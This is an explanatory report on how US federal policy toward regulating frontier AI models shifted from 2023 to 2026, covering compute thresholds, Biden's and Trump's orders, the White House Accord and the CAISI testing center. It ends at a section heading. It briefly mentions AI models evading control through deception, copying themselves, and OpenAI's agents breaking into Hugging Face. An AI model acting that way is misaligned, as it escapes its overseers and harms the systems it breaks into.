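# How US federal attitudes toward regulating frontier AI models have changed since 2023

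## Background: frontier models, kinds of rules, and the position at the end of 2023

The debate over regulating frontier AI in the United States is about what duties, if any, federal law should place on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Congress took up the question in earnest in 2023, some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next three years, the debate moved from company promises, through a deregulatory turn in 2025, to bills from both parties that would require audits, government testing or shutdown powers. The shift from voluntary to compulsory measures was uneven, since companies already had to report on very large training runs in late 2023, and the White House's 2026 measures were voluntary.

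### What a frontier model is

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on very broad data, such as text from across the internet, and that people can then adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them more narrowly, as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. The definition includes the word "could" because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. It excludes narrow systems, even alarming ones, because more targeted rules can deal with them. One such system, built for drug discovery, produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers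 set it to look for poisons.

This definition is too vague to serve as law, as Anderljung and colleagues conceded. A company needs to know before it starts training whether a rule will cover the model, but danger can be detected, if at all, only by testing the finished model. Lawmakers therefore wanted a number they could check in advance. Most federal measures use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model. A compute threshold is the number above which a rule applies, most often 10^26 in American proposals. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 combined the two approaches. The copy in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, defines the models by danger and then uses 10^26 operations as a stand-in until the Commerce Department works out something better (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development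 and Use*, 2023).

The number 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, is a total count of operations, not a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Reaching 10^26 would take roughly 530,000 of those chips for a week, or about 10,000 for a year, and somewhat more in practice because real training falls short of the rated speed. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the computing alone would cost around $100 million or more.

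Heim and Koessler preferred this measure for several reasons. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold excludes university groups and small firms. But Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use the threshold only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and to base a company's obligations on tests of the model itself.

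A threshold based on training compute misses more capable models each year, because better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. They still recommended counting only the main run, because developers refine models so often that repeated measurement would be impractical. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European Union's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. In his illustrative example, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts and reasons at length.

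One alternative to a numerical threshold is to define frontier AI by capability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does this with no fixed threshold, and lets the boundary shift with a system's tools and permissions. But then developers again cannot tell in advance whether their models are covered. For example, President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI told the National Security Agency to identify "covered frontier models" through a classified test of their cyber capabilities, and the law firm Linklaters (2026) warned clients that they might not learn the cut-off until the government had made its decision.

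The 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's 2023 order also covers more models as time passes. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the first model above it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. No known model exceeded the threshold when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (with 10 and 80 as its low and high scenarios) and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. A 2026 bill that copies the threshold therefore covers more models than the order did when it was signed, whatever the bill's sponsor intended. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard that should rise over time so that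 it catches only a few systems. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower it instead, and Heim and Koessler thought it was not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall.

### Degrees of obligation

"Regulation" covers everything from a web page to a ban. It helps to put the possible demands on a developer in rough order of weight:

1. Promise. The company announces what it will do, and nobody can penalize it for stopping.
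2. Publish. The law makes the company put certain documents before the public, typically a safety plan or a summary of test results.
3. Report. The company must tell the government about matters that it may keep from the public, such as a training run in progress or a security breach.
4. Undergo an audit. An outside assessor checks whether the company does what its plan describes, or whether the plan is any good.
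5. Submit the model for testing. Government staff, or people acting for them, examine the model itself before release.
6. Obtain permission. The company may not train or release the model until the government agrees. This is licensing.
7. Stop on order. The government can make the company halt training, withdraw a model or shut it down.

Anderljung and colleagues discussed many of the same issues in 2023. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They also wanted regulators to be able to see how models were being developed, through registration and reporting. They discussed giving an authority the power to punish violations, or requiring a license to deploy frontier models and potentially to develop them.

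The steps are ranked only roughly. An emergency shutdown power that officials may never use can burden a company less than having to get a license for every release. A voluntary measure belongs at the first step, however demanding its tests. Under the June 2026 order, for example, companies can volunteer their models for government testing, which resembles the fifth step but has no more legal force than the first. "Mandatory oversight" therefore means duties at the second step or above that a law backs with penalties.

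### Orders, rules and statutes

The legal form of a rule matters as much as what it requires. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only through powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already provides. Biden's order, for example, based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industrial supply for national defense, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports. Presidents can sign executive orders, or cancel a predecessor's, without anyone else's consent. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Trump's own orders are just as vulnerable. His June 2026 order rules out any mandatory government clearance of models, but Linklaters reminded clients that a president can revise or repeal such a provision very easily.

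An agency rule, or regulation, is harder to make and harder to remove. Congress must first have given the agency authority over the subject. The agency then usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its final choice. Companies can sue if it skips a step or exceeds its authority. A later administration normally has to go through the process again to remove a rule, though it can also decline to enforce it. In May 2025, for example, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule of January 2025 that used the 10^26 threshold.

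A statute needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes for cloture, the motion that ends debate, so one party can rarely pass a contested bill alone. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A general licensing system with its own agency, budget and penalties would need a statute. At the end of 2023, Congress had passed no statute setting safety duties specifically for frontier models.

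### The position in 2023

Many people voiced support for strict rules that year, including the head of the best-known AI company. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI systems (O'Brien, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, Associated Press, 2023). When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what he would do, Altman said he would set up a federal body to license AI projects beyond a certain level of capability, with power to revoke those licenses and enforce safety standards (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023). Licensing of this kind is the sixth step on the scale.

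Senators at the hearing were receptive, and the law firm Pillsbury counted the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among those who supported a federal AI agency. The attendance list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-037* shows that all four were visitors to the subcommittee that day, so interest extended beyond the subcommittee's own members. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, told reporters afterward that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which reported the remark, argued that the licensing plan was not ready. Anderljung and colleagues raised a more general concern that regulators need the expertise of frontier companies, and that rules drawing on it may end up favoring the industry.

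The White House obtained much lighter commitments that summer. On July 21 it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. They would report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, help users recognize AI-generated content, and give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. The rest concern information-sharing, research on social risks, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Several of these commitments resemble the middle steps of the scale, and PBS NewsHour's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon,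 Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) drew attention to the third-party oversight in some of them. But the fact sheet names no penalty, and Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) classed them all as non-binding. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed up on September 12. The administration presented the July commitments as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

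On September 8, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, announced an outline close to Altman's proposal. Under the text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and the senators suggested giving state attorneys general enforcement power as well. People harmed by an AI system could sue. The outline has no compute threshold, and its example of a covered model is GPT-4, which was already on the market. In this respect it reached further than the order Biden signed the following month, because GPT-4 fell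 below the order's threshold of 10^26 operations on Epoch AI's count.

The licensing plan was still an outline. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of the year, but the copy that AGORA collected in September 2024 was the same short list of principles. At the end of 2023, the plan had prominent supporters but no bill, fifteen companies had made promises, and a reporting duty depended on one president's order. The Commerce Department was also setting up the US AI Safety Institute to test models. Speeches that year were already near the top of the scale, but the law had barely reached the third step.

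### Main events, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting duty for models above 10^26 operations |
| September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes a rule to put that reporting on a regular schedule |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
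| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| September 29, 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome |
| First half of 2026 | The White House publishes legislative recommendations for a national AI framework |
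| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs an order that sets up voluntary early government access to advanced models |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| November 3, 2026 | Voters elect a new House and about a third of the Senate |
| December 2026 | The 119th Congress nears its end on January 3, 2027, when any bill it has not passed lapses |

### Why attitudes need several kinds of evidence

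Politicians' attitudes have to be inferred from signs that take different amounts of effort and risk to give. Public statements take the least. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his call for licensing two years earlier, and the change did him no visible harm. Introducing a bill takes some staff work and publicly ties the sponsor to a text, but a senator can do it confident that the bill will never reach the floor. A recorded vote is riskier because opponents can use it at the next election, though a single vote often mixes several questions, and a senator who voted to protect state AI laws may have cared more about the states than about AI. An executive order commits agencies to work for as long as the president wants it. Companies and donors spend money on lobbying and campaigns,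 which is good evidence of what they want but rather poor evidence of what the lawmakers they lobby or fund believe. Answering a poll takes a few minutes, and most respondents never have to choose between AI rules and something else they care about.

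## Presidential orders and White House frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Of the main White House documents on frontier AI since 2023, only the earliest, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, placed a legal duty on developers. It required companies to report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked it, and the documents he issued afterward either gave work to federal agencies and Congress or invited companies to cooperate. The table places each document on the scale of obligations, which runs from a promise (1) to an order to stop (7).

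| Document | Date | What it asks of frontier developers | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Report (3), until January 20, 2025 |
| Executive Order 14179 | January 23, 2025 | Nothing | None |
| AI Action Plan | July 23, 2025 | Nothing compulsory | None |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 11, 2025 | Nothing yet, but it starts work on a possible federal disclosure standard | None, with a route to publish (2) or report (3) |
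| National Policy Framework | March 20, 2026 | Nothing unless Congress acts | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | An invitation to give the government early access to models | Promise (1), for an activity like testing (5) |
| White House Accord | September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Promise (1), for an activity like an audit (4) |

An executive order is good evidence of what a president is willing to sign, but weaker evidence of what happens after the signing. Executive Orders 14365 and 14409 both end with standard clauses that limit agencies to acting within their available funds and give no one outside the government a right to enforce the order in court.

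### Biden's reporting duty

Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or that showed an intent to develop them. The order used this term for general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Each company had to report its current and planned training runs and the security around them, who held the model weights and how it protected them, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behavior (Federal Register, 2023).

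The duty to report test results was limited. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report only the results of tests it had chosen to run on certain dangers: help with making biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The reporting section did not empower officials to examine a model themselves or delay its release.

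Besides the general threshold of 10^26 training operations, Biden set a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, housed in a single data center and connected by fast networking, also had to report its location and size. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Officials would therefore learn where someone could train a frontier model, as well as who planned to. Under a separate statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

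The duty covered planned training as well as finished models, so it could apply before any released model crossed the general threshold. It required a company to tell the government what it was doing, but did not stop the company from continuing.

Agencies seem to have taken the order seriously while it was in force. In July 2024 the White House announced that they had completed every task due within 270 days on schedule (UPI, *White House announces new AI actions as Apple signs on*, 2024), though this was the administration's own account. It also announced that day that Apple had joined the voluntary commitments, bringing the number of companies to sixteen.

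### The reversal of 2025

Trump ended the reporting duty on January 20, 2025, with Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a long list of Biden's orders. Almost fifteen months of agency work had rested on an executive order, which a later president could rescind. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from Congress's research staff, gives the title of Trump's order as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions".

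Revoking an order does not by itself cancel the guidance and proposed rules that agencies have issued under it. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. Trump did not replace the old duty on developers with a new one. According to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), he issued a fuller order only in June 2026, more than 16 months after the revocation.

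Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), was published on July 23, 2025. AGORA classes it as applying mainly to government rather than private companies. The administration later summed it up as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations. But the plan also addressed security. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) drew clients' attention to export controls, the protection of intellectual property and national security screening. Even in the most deregulatory year of the period, the White House wanted the government to know what frontier models could do. The plan recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluate them for national security risks in partnership with their developers, so the testing depended on the companies' agreement.

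### One national standard: December 2025 and March 2026

By the end of 2025, Trump's main complaint was about state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace 50 conflicting state ones. He argued that different rules in every state are hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups, and that some states regulate business beyond their borders (Federal Register, 2025). He also said some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" as an example. In a statement in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he added that China would easily catch up without a single federal standard.

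The standard he described would be a federal ceiling, since it would forbid state laws that conflict with his policy. An executive order alone cannot create one. Trump therefore told the Attorney General to challenge state laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them. He also asked two of his advisers to draft legislation that would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety, data center infrastructure and what state governments buy.

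In one provision, Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. A standard with legal force would be the first federal requirement on frontier developers since he revoked Biden's order. But the chairman did not have to adopt one, and his 90-day deadline for opening the proceeding would not start until the Commerce Department had published its list of state laws. The standard would also override conflicting state laws, so a weak one could leave companies with fewer duties than before.

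The draft legislation took the form of a National Policy Framework, a set of recommendations for writing the minimally burdensome standard into law, which the White House sent to Congress on March 20, 2026. AGORA's copy of the document (White House, 2026), collected that July, still listed it as proposed. The Congressional Research Service highlighted one part relevant to frontier models, a recommendation to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" about them in consultation with industry. Under this recommendation, the government would make plans, but developers would have no definite obligations.

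### Executive Order 14409, June 2026

On June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had raised alarm about AI-assisted hacking, Trump signed an order that invites the government to look at models before release. Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the defense of government computers and critical infrastructure. Its third section sets up a procedure for frontier models, which works as follows under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*:

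1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. They had 60 days, until August 1.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold.
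4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include operators of power grids or banks, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come before any public release. They are a maximum, so a participating company can give the government less time. The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. Officials can share what they learn with the developer and help choose who gets the model first, but they gain no power to keep it off the market. The procedure gives defenders a head start on attackers, but it was not designed to certify that a model is safe.

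Trump's order also covers fewer risks than Biden's reporting duty. Biden's duty included biological weapons and self-replication as well as hacking, while a model becomes "covered" under Trump's order only because of its cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

Trump also included a clause saying that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot cite this part of the order as a basis for licensing, but Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep their powers under other statutes. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress consider how such action might affect companies' compliance.

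Trump had refused to sign an earlier version of the order. He canceled a signing event planned for May 21, which several companies had expected their executives to attend, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The May draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, three times as long as the final order. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* suggested that a longer period might have looked too burdensome in a fast-moving industry.

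Otherwise the two versions seem to have been much alike. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump signed "practically the same document" after all, and his adviser David Sacks won a delay but lost the larger argument. In both versions, the government would set the standard for a covered model and companies would choose whether to participate. The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore made the scheme easier on companies but left it voluntary. The analysis also mentions a lingering fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

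The order's success depends on details it leaves open. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers could decline to take part, that officials could draw the criteria too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse it is supposed to run for software vulnerability reports. In early August, administration officials met the leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. But the government kept the framework itself private, so outsiders could not compare its final terms with the order. The secrecy annoyed smaller AI companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

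Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum directing defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. He wanted the government to examine these models partly because he wanted it to use them.

### The White House Accord, September 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by September the heads of several AI companies were publicly asking to slow down. Trump responded on September 29 by signing an agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The other signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become part of SpaceX.

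They committed their companies to "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* sets out:

- Internal controls, which monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
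- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers more than the June order, including biological and chemical threats and the model's own conduct. Its weak point is the standard the auditor applies. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that the signers named no common auditor or testing method, and agreed to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own controls without finding that they are strict enough.

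The companies agreed to some deadlines on December 3, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by December 31, 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. These dates let outsiders check whether a company has at least set up what it promised. But an auditor could start work a month before the company had minimum standards to audit against.

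None of this has direct legal force. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee the effort, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies were already taking some of the measures, or had promised to, according to the same article. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Amodei, who had just signed the Accord, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

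It could gain some force indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a company that breaks a public commitment may face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it has misled investors. Customers could write the four layers into contracts, and courts or insurers could start to treat them as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that never signed. These routes are slow, and each depends on someone bringing a case or insisting on a contract term.

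Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023, which also included outside testing and carried no penalty, are the obvious precedent for the Accord. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the sixteen signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Several had made progress, particularly on red-teaming and cybersecurity, but it was unclear whether the pledge was the reason. The Accord improves on the pledge by assigning the checking to named groups inside and outside the company, but it also depends on continued interest from the White House.

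One sentence in the Accord went further than anything in Trump's June order: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Trump signed the Accord, as did the heads of companies that would have to obey the resulting law. The sentence is heavily hedged and mentions no date or bill, and the Biden White House had been firmer in July 2023, when it said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Still, Trump had spent most of September dismissing new rules, and he now acknowledged in writing that compulsory audits could one day be reasonable.

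On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and places no duty on private companies. The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of the new term. If Congress adopted that definition, it could change the scope of existing AI laws.

### Trump's statements and two readings of his policy

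Trump's public statements that month were much more hostile to regulation than the texts he signed. On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI models, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Over the following days, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On September 14 he wrote that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner counted this as his third rejection of safety rules in three days (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). He also called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (MeriTalk, *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*). On September 26 he said the country was "not going to be putting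 on brakes" (CBS News), and on the day he signed the Accord he promised never to "stifle" the technology.

Throughout, he argued that whoever leads in AI wins, so a rule that slows American companies helps China. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science advisory council, told Altman and Amodei that he would support them if they slowed down, and that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". On this view, a pause is a business decision, and a company that fears liability for a damaging cyberattack already has good reason to pause.

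Some observers nevertheless saw a change of course in the June order. Cameron's (2026) report in *Scientific American* was titled *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) called the change a full circle in 17 months. This view has some basis. In January 2025 Trump ended the only federal requirement that developers describe unreleased models to the government. By June 2026 he was asking them to hand over the models themselves, and by September he had endorsed outside audits and the monitoring of alignment.

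The other reading is that Trump kept a voluntary policy and gave it a stronger security purpose. The Congressional Research Service took roughly this view, describing Executive Order 14409 as broadly continuing a federal approach of voluntary testing and partnership with companies. It saw the larger shift in the policy's focus, from AI safety under Biden toward protection against threats such as cyberattacks. Early access was not new either, since NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major models before and after their public release. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets Trump's cooperation with industry against Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

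The texts fit this second reading better. Trump became more interested in examining frontier models, and the Accord extended that interest beyond hacking, but he signed nothing after January 2025 that requires developers to submit their models for examination. Comparing Trump with Biden also makes the change look larger than it was, because Biden's order required companies to send information but never required government testing before release.

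Neither reading fully explains the suspension of Anthropic's model, which was compulsory and had nothing to do with a promise. Trump seemed to see no contradiction. In his September 14 posts, he boasted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He seems to object more to general rules fixed in advance, which would bind companies whoever was president, than to using government power against a particular company when he thinks it necessary.

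## What federal agencies did, and what they can require without a new law

Federal agencies have no general power to regulate frontier models. They can ask developers to cooperate, or they can compel them under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as military supply, exports and consumer protection. In 2026 the Trump administration used two of these statutory powers forcefully, both times against Anthropic.

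| Legal basis | What an agency can do with it | Use since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a developer | Test a model before release, if the developer consents | The Commerce Department's testing center, since August 2024 |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from companies | Biden's reporting duty, until January 2025 |
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a license to export controlled technology | The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
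| Supply-chain security statutes | Keep a supplier out of government contracts | The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Investigate unfair or deceptive business practices | An investigation of AI companies, confirmed in September 2026 |

### The Commerce Department's testing center

The US AI Safety Institute started in November 2023 as part of NIST, and its mission included evaluating advanced models, according to MeriTalk. It had no power to demand a model or delay a release, so it depended on developers' consent from the beginning. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

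In early 2025 the institute narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted the change as a further sign that the administration was putting innovation first.

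The center's duties changed less than its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the voluntary agreements and the testing, and directed staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also added tasks, including checking foreign models for hidden back doors and opposing other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

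By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five leading developers. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month, and had already renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. This matched the AI Action Plan's recommendation to test in partnership with developers.

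The center has remained small. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the center's funds for the year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times that amount and more than three times as many staff. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI could use more resources, partly because its experts can earn far more in industry. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind a bill to make the center permanent, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

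The center also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days into the job after realizing he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the director of NIST became acting director.

The public learned less about the center's work as the models grew more capable. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing model assessments. The halt may not have covered everything, since the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. Transformer also noticed that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit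 the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That could reflect the difference in staff, or CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

The center's latest name, CAISSI, follows Trump's September order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics quoted in the story feared that officials might soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought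 being closer to Trump could bring the center more influence and money.

### How the June 2026 order divides the work

Under Trump's June order, the most important decision is which models count as "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA makes it based on classified tests. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST, and the White House text does not mention CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this leaves the decision with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

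CAISI still leads the government's unclassified evaluations under Lutnick's instructions. Its work covers biological and chemical dangers, which the June order leaves out. It overlaps with the NSA's work on cyber capabilities, where CAISI has its own agreements with developers and can also test in classified settings. The NSA has more experience of hacking, but outsiders cannot check a secret test or threshold. The government could therefore tell a company that its model is dangerous enough to count as "covered" without the public learning why.

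### Compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act

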